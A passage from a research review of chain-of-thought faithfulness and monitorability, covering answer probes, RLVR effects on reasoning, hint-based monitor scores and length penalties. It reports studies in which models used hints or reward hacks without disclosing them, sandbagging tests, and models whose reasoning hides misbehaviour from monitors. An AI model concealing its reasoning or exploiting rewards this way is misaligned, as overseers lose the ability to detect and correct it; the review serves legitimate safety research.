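Forcing an answer after every sentence takes many extra runs per response. A probe is cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers record activations from many responses, label them with the answer the model eventually gave, fit the classifier, and test it on new responses. For a multiple-choice question, a linear probe calculates

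$$P(\text{answer}=k)=\operatorname{softmax}(W h_t+b)_k$$

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the activation at token *t*, and training sets *W* and *b*. The softmax turns the scores for the options into probabilities.

Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer only 32% of the time, close to chance, apparently because a single token seldom carries the answer. They therefore used an attention probe, which first takes a weighted average of the activations so far:

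$$\bar h_t=\sum_{j\le t}a_j h_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le t}a_j=1$$

The probe learns which tokens to give a large weight *a<sub>j</sub>*. Its accuracy was 88%, averaged over all positions in a response. An identical probe trained on random labels scored 28%, which suggests that the first probe was reading information already in the activations.

### Comparing the probe with the written text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues used these probes to look for performative reasoning in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They took questions from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: with the probe, with early answering, and by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and output the answer it pointed to, or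 "N/A" if it pointed to none. If the first two methods succeed well before the text reader does, the model has an answer that its written reasoning doesn't yet show.

On MMLU, the probe and early answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader became accurate later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much less accurate and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the reader's and the probe's accuracy rose over the response. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker.

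One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in R1's eventual answer was over 90% as soon as the question ended. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

The size of the gap depends partly on the text reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. A reader allowed to guess earlier would probably have found the answer sooner. But the instructions were the same for both question sets, so they don't easily explain why the gap was so much larger on MMLU.

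Larger models had answers available earlier, probably because they can recall more facts without working them out. On MMLU, the probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, 73% for the 32-billion one and 88% for R1 itself. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a broader study of nine models on seven benchmarks, found that internal commitment and the stated answer coincided on 61.9% of steps.

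Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on difficulty, whereas Scalena and colleagues find that it depends more on the model. The difference in their samples may explain part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and these easy recall questions produced most of the performative reasoning on MMLU.

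### Does backtracking reflect real doubt?

If a model has already settled on its answer, phrases such as "wait, let me reconsider" might not reflect any real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step that contained backtracking, an announced realization or a reconsideration. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These made up 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU.

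These confident responses had 0.020 such turning points per step, against 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a twofold difference is too small to support that claim. Together with the overall rates, these figures imply that about 15% of R1's turning points, and 10% of GPT-OSS's, came in responses where the probe was confident throughout. The comparison group also includes responses with no large shift, because it contains every response in which confidence was ever below 90%.

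The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shifts, and the results changed with the choice of window and threshold.

Backtracking is more common where the model seems unsure, which is evidence that it isn't only a learned performance. But this doesn't establish that any particular "wait" marks a change of mind. Difficult questions could produce both more doubt and more backtracking, even if doubt at a given step isn't linked to backtracking at that step.

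### What a decodable answer proves

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the final answer, but the model may not have finished deciding. When R1 answered a question about Python syntax, for example, the probe reached 90% confidence in option B, which fits Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the fact that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer. Even a perfectly calibrated probe is wrong on one in ten of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence.

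A probe may also pick up the option that the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next option mentioned and for the final answer. They applied both just before a model named a wrong option in a synthetic puzzle. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-option probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, close to chance. A researcher who used only ordinary answer probes at such points could mistake a passing mention for a decision.

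This problem probably doesn't explain the results in *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues applied an attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, and found that the final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. The probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points before the reasoning had referred to any option by letter.

A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe finds. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could read the carried digits in addition problems from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Dalton then replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 attempts, this never produced the complete answer that the new carry should have given. A more elaborate method succeeded in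 at most 12.5% of cases.

Stronger evidence comes from steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model writes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on yes-or-no tasks. Before any reasoning, their probes could predict the answer well on most tasks, though less well on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Steering often flipped the answer, and the model sometimes wrote a false premise to support the new one, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may partly have pushed the answer directly. The five models were also ordinary chat models. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes predicted the answer with some success, but steering had little success in changing it.

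Early decisions seem especially common when a model chooses whether to use a tool. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes detect this choice before the model generated its first reasoning token, and steering reversed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. This fits Datta and colleagues' finding that reasoning almost never changed which tool a model picked.

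In other settings, the answer appears late. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined models deciding whether to act or abstain. A probe predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and became accurate only at the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step on grade-school maths problems and found that the answer was almost never available early.

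Even when a model settles on its answer early, as in the "New World Order" case, the explanation that follows can still be accurate.

### A check that changes 4% of answers

Datta et al. and Scalena et al. locate the point where the answer settles in hindsight, as the last time the answer changes. If a late check overturns the answer, that check becomes the last change. By definition, then, the text after this point never changes the answer, which makes checking look less useful than it is.

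Suppose a model reaches an answer after 1,000 tokens, is right 80% of the time at that point, and then uses 500 more tokens to check the answer. In 96 of 100 runs, the check confirms the answer, so early answering would classify the last third of the reasoning as unused. In the other four runs, the check changes the answer. If all four changes correct a mistake, accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If three correct a mistake and one replaces a right answer with a wrong one, accuracy rises to 82%. If all four replace one wrong answer with another, accuracy stays at 80%.

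A probe at token 1,000 could predict the final answer with 96% accuracy. Stopping there would save a third of the tokens and keep 95% of the original accuracy, with 80 right answers per 100 runs instead of 84. In the best case, those four lost answers are the check's entire benefit. The check uses 50,000 tokens per 100 runs, or 12,500 for each extra right answer, which a user might consider too many.

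Stopping early without losing accuracy requires a way to identify the runs that need the check. Suppose a probe marks ten of the 100 runs as doubtful, and those ten include all four runs in which the check changes the answer. Checking only those ten would save 30% of all tokens without reducing accuracy.

Real models behave much like the one in this example. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and used a language model to find every point where the reasoning stated a candidate answer. Over 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than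 on hard ones, where mistakes were more likely.

### How much reasoning can a model skip?

Early exit applies these findings by stopping the reasoning when a signal suggests that the answer won't change. Boppana and colleagues stop when the probe's confidence passes a threshold and take the option the probe rates most likely as the answer. Their abstract reports up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the commitment boundary and report cutting reasoning by up to 55%.

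Other methods decide when to stop reasoning without a probe. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and stops the reasoning once this uncertainty has levelled off. Kang and colleagues stop the reasoning after it has produced a few plausible candidate answers.

Savings mean little without the accuracy that goes with them:

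| Study | Model and task | Tokens saved | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 68% | Keeps 97% of the original |
| Boppana and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% | Keeps 97% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 39% | Keeps 89% of the original |
| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500, stricter rule | 26% | Keeps 98% of the original |
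| Scalena and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, logic puzzles | 6% | Falls from 97% to 86% |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice and mathematics | 500 tokens per question | Falls by less than 2% |
| Kang and colleagues | Five sets of mathematics problems | 24.5% | Falls by up to 2.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | MATH-500 and AIME 2025 | 12–22% | No loss |

If a model with 90% accuracy keeps 97% of it, its accuracy falls to about 87%. That loss is similar in size to the entire gain from rechecking in Kang and colleagues' study. On mathematics, the share of tokens that can be saved without losing accuracy is closer to a fifth than to a half. The logic puzzle results suggest caution about using a probe on unfamiliar tasks, since Scalena and colleagues trained theirs only on mathematics. Wang and colleagues' rule often saves nothing on problems that the model can't solve, because the model's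 uncertainty never levels off and it uses the whole token budget.

Reasoning that doesn't change an answer may still be useful. Scalena and colleagues suggest that it could help the model judge its own confidence or handle follow-up questions. It can also be useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two models to imitate reasoning that stopped at either the first or the sixth candidate answer, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer reasoning raised accuracy by about four points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were more often correct.

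These experiments don't show why the models wrote the unused text. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning and in models trained only to imitate another model's reasoning, so a model can learn to write unused text without being rewarded for it. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, the loss averaging, the correctness reward or a reward model could each have contributed. Researchers can't separate these causes by studying a finished model. They would need to compare training runs that differ in only one part of the objective and measure, during training, how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

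## Does training on correct answers make reasoning more faithful?

Several groups have tested the same models before and after RLVR, and their results look contradictory. Answers often depended less on the written steps after training in small models that had no earlier training in reasoning. In models that already reasoned at length, the reasoning became easier to monitor at first, but this improvement mostly stopped as training continued. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups trained on different tasks and measured different properties.

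### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a finer version of early answering. Suppose a model writes *T* tokens of reasoning about a question *q* and then answers *y*. The experimenters cut the reasoning after *k* tokens, make the model answer, and record the probability *p<sub>k</sub>* that it gives to *y*. They compare this with *p<sub>T</sub>*, the probability after all the reasoning, and average over every cutting point:

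$$p_k=P(y\mid q,\,t_1,\dots,t_k),\qquad \text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart:

$$\text{JS}(a,b)=\tfrac12 D(a,m)+\tfrac12 D(b,m),\qquad m=\tfrac{a+b}{2},\qquad D(a,m)=a\ln\frac{a}{m}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-m}$$

Suppose the reasoning has 100 tokens, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.25 if the reasoning is cut anywhere in the first 80 tokens and 0.95 if it is cut later. Each early cut contributes 0.29, so CIR is 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.23. If the probability is 0.95 from the first token, CIR is zero. Padding the reasoning with another 300 tokens after the answer has settled would also lower CIR, from 0.23 to 0.06, although the first 80 tokens matter as much as before.

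The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is about whether an outsider could get the answer from the text. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, which leaves *t*′. A verifier (GPT-4o mini in the main experiments) then has to follow the remaining steps and give an answer, once with the question in view and once without it:

$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(q,t')=\hat y(t')\big]$$

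Here *ŷ* is the verifier's answer, and the right-hand side is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

In the triangle example, "the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13, so add 5, 12 and 13" leads the verifier to 30 with or without the question. "Apply Pythagoras' theorem and add the three sides" isn't enough without the question, because the lengths appear only there. Taken literally, the formula would also give a 1 if the verifier replied "no answer found" in both cases. Vague reasoning scored close to zero in practice, so either the scoring must have treated such cases differently or the verifier must have given an answer when it had the question.

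Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a verifier can sometimes reach the answer even when steps are missing. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Neither measure would detect a concealed influence, such as a professor's hint that the model used but left out of its reasoning.

### Forty puzzles

Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had not been trained to write out its reasoning before answering. They trained it with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators whose answers a program can check. The tasks included rotating matrices, counting letters, solving small sudokus and finding the orthocentre of a triangle. They ran training separately for each task, using 20,000 examples and allowing at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning per response.

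CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, while each held steady or rose on the rest, so these counts alone show no overall trend. More importantly, 18 tasks finished with a CIR below 0.1, meaning that cutting the reasoning almost anywhere left the answer nearly unchanged.

Tasks that started with high CIR tended to end with high CIR (rank correlation 0.40), and the correlation was stronger for SR (0.62). On the orthocentre problems, the model learned to write out slopes, line equations and their intersection, and both scores were high. On the matrix problems, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the task.

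In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reasoning for one logic puzzle shrank to the three words "reasoning process here", copied from the placeholder in the prompt. Such short reasoning makes padding an unlikely explanation for the low scores. Across tasks, shorter reasoning went with lower CIR, and the correlation was 0.7 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the GRPO code divided each response's loss by its length, as the original formula does, it would have favoured the shorter of two correct responses, which could have contributed to the shrinking.

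Tasks with larger gains in accuracy tended to have larger gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but accuracy gains had no clear relation to CIR (0.17). SR improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. It fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

With the same setup on the most difficult level of the MATH competition problems, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The reasoning also grew longer and more detailed. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks. SR generally improved for the 7-billion-parameter model, but its CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

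### Training with no reasoning at all

A natural explanation is that the model could learn many of these puzzles without writing out any steps. Yu and colleagues checked this by repeating the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model trained without reasoning did as well or slightly better, by about 5 points on average. Where at least one score had ended higher, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points ahead.

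This is good evidence that the reasoning contributed nothing to what the model learned on the low-scoring tasks. A correctness reward then does not encourage the model to keep the text informative, because a response with a vague plan gets the same reward as one that writes out every step.

It doesn't follow that reasoning couldn't have helped on those tasks. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with scores near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions to them, as if explaining the method to a student. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions, leaving out the final answers. The approximate scores after the reinforcement learning that followed were:

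| Expert solutions imitated | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the imitation stage and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. So written steps were useful for these puzzles, but reinforcement learning alone had not produced them. It can reinforce only what the model already writes sometimes, and this model rarely wrote usable steps for rotating a matrix or counting bits. Some of the accuracy gain may come from problem-solving methods the model learned from o3-mini. But even two or eight examples, too few to teach a model much about eight different puzzles, were enough to stop SR from collapsing.

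### Adding the measures to the reward

The other remedy needs no expert. Yu and colleagues added one of the two scores to the reward for a correct answer:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R=R_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Estimating CIR from ten cutting points instead of one per token saved computation. Setting α and β to 1 gave the best balance. Accuracy stayed about level with ordinary RLVR, even though a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns as much at that weight as a right answer without it. Three extra runs with β = 0.8 also ended at similar accuracy, though the model learned more slowly at first. Rewarding either score generally raised the other.

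A model could increase its SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, which would let the verifier solve the problem without being given the question separately. To check for this, Yu and colleagues rescored the same reasoning with SR−, a stricter version that also deletes any paraphrase of the question. SR− rose as well, which suggests that copying was not the main cause of the gains.

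That check covers one trick, but CIR might encourage another. A model scores higher if its forced answers stay wrong until late in the reasoning, so it could hold back the decisive step. In a separate check, language models acting as judges found more concrete steps and explicit calculations after training with either reward. This is evidence against a purely cosmetic change, although the wording became less varied. The extra rewards barely improved accuracy on tasks that the model could hardly solve at the start. They only favour some of the model's own attempts over others, whereas expert solutions add information about how to do a task.

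### Scoring a monitor

Other studies measured whether a reader of the reasoning can tell what influenced the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a score for this called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

In a hint test, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases the monitor flags among those in which the hint changed the answer. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of the remaining cases that the monitor clears. The score is the product of the two rates, which is the square of their geometric mean, hence the name. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72.

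Because the score multiplies the true positive rate by the true negative rate, a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that ignores the text and flags a random share *f* of cases scores *f*(1 − *f*), which is at most 0.25. So a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than guessing could achieve, and a score near zero can mean that the monitor rarely flags anything.

### Early gains that level off

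In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used this score to follow a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation and Qwen3-4B through training. Both models already wrote long reasoning. The reward depended only on correct answers and format. They trained the models on mathematics, code, science, or instruction following, in which a program checks whether a response obeys stated constraints, and on two mixtures of these data, one with instruction following and one without. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the monitor, mostly in hint tests.

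Earlier work had found that monitorability often improves at the start of RLVR, although nothing in the reward asks for it. Xiong and colleagues call this a "free gift" and tested how general it is. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and several sets of test questions:

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
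| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The method exaggerates the contrast between the early and late columns. The early figure is the best result in the first 300 steps compared with the starting model, and the late figure is the further gain over that best result. If the score only varied at random, picking the highest early value would still show a gain, and later scores would probably not exceed it by much. The 0.06 gain for science could be almost entirely due to this effect. The gains of 0.15 and 0.17 are harder to explain this way, and the full training curves in most tests also climb quickly and then flatten or dip.

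Monitorability didn't improve in every case either. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science alone, its monitorability fell slightly on science questions and much further on code and on a test for sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do.

Instruction-following data helped most when the model also trained on other material. Xiong and colleagues trained both models for 600 steps on everything else, then for 600 steps on instruction following. This sequence gave the highest peak scores, 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the R1 distillation, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for the mixture without instruction-following data. However, the sequence included more training, 1,200 steps instead of 800. Training the R1 distillation on instruction following alone gave a peak of 0.388, lower than the mixture without instruction-following data, and made the model considerably worse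 at its other tasks.

Becoming more capable didn't reliably make a model more monitorable. The correlation between accuracy and g-mean² was positive for some combinations of model and subject and negative for others. Skill at following instructions didn't predict monitorability well, even though training on instructions tended to raise monitorability.

### Problem difficulty

The difficulty of the training problems had a large effect on g-mean². Xiong and colleagues sorted mathematics problems by how many of 16 attempts the R1 distillation got right, then trained it separately on each group for 400 steps. The average g-mean² was 0.39 after training on easy problems, 0.36 on a mixture and 0.21 on hard ones. On mathematics, the model trained on hard problems scored only 0.06.

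How often the models succeeded may explain why this differs from the results of Yu and colleagues, whose model wrote more useful reasoning after training on hard mathematics. Their model's accuracy on those problems rose from 11% to 56%, so it often received a reward. Xiong and colleagues suspect that their own model succeeded too rarely to settle into consistent ways of reasoning, and its accuracy was also much lower than that of the other two models. It seems to matter whether training leads the model to solutions that need the reasoning. Training can fail to do this when the problems are too hard or when the model can solve them without writing any text.

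Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions. It fell as logic puzzles got bigger, and it was lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. Yet in *Reasoning Theater*, the reasoning of large models tracked their answers more closely on graduate-level questions than on recall questions. Both results can be true, because a model may need its written steps on a hard question and still use a hint without mentioning it. Xiong and colleagues similarly propose that models rely on hints when they can't derive the answer themselves.

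Noise is another possible explanation. An unsure model may answer the same hard question differently from run to run. Some of its switches to the hinted option will then happen by chance, and its reasoning can't disclose an influence that didn't exist. Xiong and colleagues excluded tests in which the intervention changed fewer than 5% of answers, but this removes only the worst cases. Guan, Wang and colleagues later released code for g-mean² with a filter designed for this problem (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

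### Attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models that accompanied higher monitorability. One was lower entropy, meaning the model spreads its probability over fewer possible continuations. On a set of medical questions, entropy and g-mean² had a correlation of about −0.82 across the R1 distillation's checkpoints. A model that keeps to a few familiar patterns of reasoning may be easier to read.

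The other change was in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes new ones. Xiong and colleagues found that when monitorability was higher, the answer attended less to the reasoning, and both the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt. If training had made the reasoning more important, one would expect the answer to attend to it more.

The hint is in the prompt, so a model that refers to its prompt more often will probably mention the hint more often too. That would raise g-mean² even if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning any more than before. It would also explain why instruction-following data helps, since that data rewards a model for taking account of everything in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning mentions the hint but still doesn't produce the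 answer.

Averaged attention is a crude guide to what a model uses. A more direct test, a version of the corruption test that changed only the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, gave a more reassuring result. For Qwen3-4B, the checkpoints with higher g-mean² were usually also the ones whose answers followed the altered reasoning. For the R1 distillation, the two measures agreed in mathematics but less consistently on general questions. So the gains in Qwen3-4B probably involve more than mentioning hints, but it is unclear whether the same is true of the smaller R1 distillation.

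### When the reward pays for following the hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, had already found the same rise and plateau in a Claude model. They trained it on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers, and ran hint tests during training. Among answers influenced by the hint, the share whose reasoning mentioned it rose early, by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA relative to the starting rates, then levelled off at 28% and 20%.

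Their second experiment trained the model in six environments where the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. Giving the hinted answer was therefore a reward hack, a way to score well without doing the intended task. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

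The arithmetic experiment with planted hints described earlier had a similar outcome. In both experiments, training made the model use the hint far more, but the model almost never disclosed it. When hints appear only in the test, as in Xiong and colleagues' runs, training can't reinforce using them without disclosing it, so disclosure can improve. A developer who finds a modest gain in disclosure on standard hint tests therefore can't assume that the reasoning would reveal a shortcut learned during training, which is usually the more worrying case.

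### Comparing the studies

| Study | Starting model | Training task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, new to reasoning | 40 puzzles, separately | CIR and SR | Fell on 19 and 17 |
| Yu and colleagues | Same setup | Hardest MATH problems | CIR and SR | Both rose |
| Xiong and colleagues | Two small reasoning models | Mathematics, code, science, instructions | g-mean², mostly with hints | Usually rose early, then levelled off |
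| Chen and colleagues | Claude | Mathematics and coding | Share of hints disclosed | Rose, then levelled off at 20–28% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude | Questions that reward a hinted wrong answer | Share of hints disclosed | Below 2% in five of six environments |
| Guan and colleagues | OpenAI's frontier models | Large-scale reinforcement learning | g-mean² | No material decrease |

A model's g-mean² can rise while its CIR falls, because the same response can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose a model reads a professor's hint, writes "The professor says B, and I'll go with that", and answers B. A monitor would easily identify the hint's influence, so the response helps g-mean². But if the model would have answered B without writing anything, the CIR is close to zero. A long derivation that the model relies on throughout can have a high CIR even if it never mentions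 the hint that influenced it.

The starting model probably explains much of the remaining difference in results. Xiong and colleagues began with models that already wrote detailed reasoning, and Yu and colleagues created roughly the same condition by having their model imitate expert solutions, so in both cases reinforcement learning could build on existing reasoning. Nobody has yet applied CIR, SR and g-mean² to the same training run, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the measure.

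### Frontier models and the role of pretraining

Most of these experiments used small models. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues studied reinforcement learning at the scale of OpenAI's leading models and found that it didn't materially reduce monitorability. Longer reasoning was generally more monitorable. OpenAI still warned in its summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that monitorability might be fragile to changes in training procedure, data and scale.

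The decrease that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra came later. According to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that make models monitorable and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

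One of these properties is how much a model needs to write. The institute gave models mathematics problems and had them answer without writing out any working. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. These times describe how hard the problems are for a person, and the model may answer much faster.

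Pretraining seems to drive much of a model's ability to do without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do better without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts ordinary text more accurately. Some architecture changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. It also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times and so allows more computation before the model writes anything.

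A model that can solve a problem silently may still write accurate reasoning and use it, but rewarding correct answers may do less to ensure that it does. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning became uninformative mostly on tasks that the model could learn without it. A better base model can learn more tasks without written reasoning, so the same reward would make fewer answers depend on that reasoning unless developers moved to harder problems. This is an extrapolation from a 3-billion-parameter model, and the study's comparison of model sizes is some evidence against it, since the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning usually became easier to verify during training.

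Reinforcement learning may also affect controllability, a model's ability to change what its reasoning shows on request, which could in principle let it keep incriminating content out. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell as models went through more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and judged that it was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. These findings are compatible, since the effect may depend on what the training rewards. OpenAI also describes controllability and silent problem-solving as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both measure what a model can leave out of its reasoning, but a model may not use that ability in ordinary work.

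## What do length penalties and caps do to faithfulness?

Long reasoning is slow and expensive to generate, so developers often change the reward to make models write less. Studies conflict on whether this makes the remaining text less faithful, mostly because researchers score the hint test differently. In small models trained on ordinary mathematics, shorter reasoning has so far disclosed reliance on hints more often than longer reasoning has. The effect is much less clear when the model has a shortcut to hide.

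Asking a model to keep its reasoning short often isn't enough. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) put a token limit in the prompt for two models distilled from R1. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 3,435 tokens when the limit was 256 and 3,815 when it was 4,096.

### A penalty relative to other correct rollouts

Arora and Zanette's reward compares each right answer's length with that of the other right answers to the same question:

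$$R_i=\text{accuracy}_i\times\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big),\qquad z_i=\frac{|o_i|-\mu}{s}$$

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right rollouts, and σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1. The constant α, also below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The reward for a right answer is more than 1 − α at any length, so it is always higher than the reward for a wrong one.

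Suppose α is 0.4 and the model writes four rollouts, three of them right. The right ones have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 816. Arora and Zanette calculate each advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other rollouts:

| Rollout | z | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.91 | +0.41 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0.80 | +0.27 |
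| Right, 3,000 tokens | +1.22 | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | – | 0 | −0.80 |

The wrong rollout is the shortest and gains nothing from it. All three right rollouts have positive advantages, but the shortest has the largest.

If we remove the wrong rollout, as if the model always solved this question, the advantages become +0.16, 0 and −0.16, and the update depends only on length. A plain correctness reward would produce no update on such an easy question, but adding the length penalty trains the model to be brief.

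Responses did shrink most on easy problems. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy followed by average tokens:

| Benchmark | Before training | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.0%; 1,547 | 92.6%; 1,271 | 90.3%; 528 | 83.6%; 133 |
| MATH-500 | 93.2%; 4,086 | 92.7%; 3,416 | 91.0%; 2,568 | 84.4%; 1,678 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.3%; 12,837 | 54.1%; 11,800 | 53.0%; 10,802 | 49.9%; 8,798 |

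Responses got shorter even with no length penalty (α = 0). Arora and Zanette traced this to training code that divides each response's loss by its length, which favours short correct answers. With a corrected loss, the average reduction in length was 0.6% instead of 15.2%. Comparing a penalised model with the original can therefore overstate the penalty's effect. A model trained the same way with α = 0 is the better baseline.

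Arora and Zanette also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all three rollouts in the example are right, that division makes the advantages +1.22, 0 and −1.22 whatever the value of α, so a mild penalty affects training as strongly as a severe one. When they tried including the division, length fell quickly and accuracy dropped sharply.

### Late penalties and hard caps

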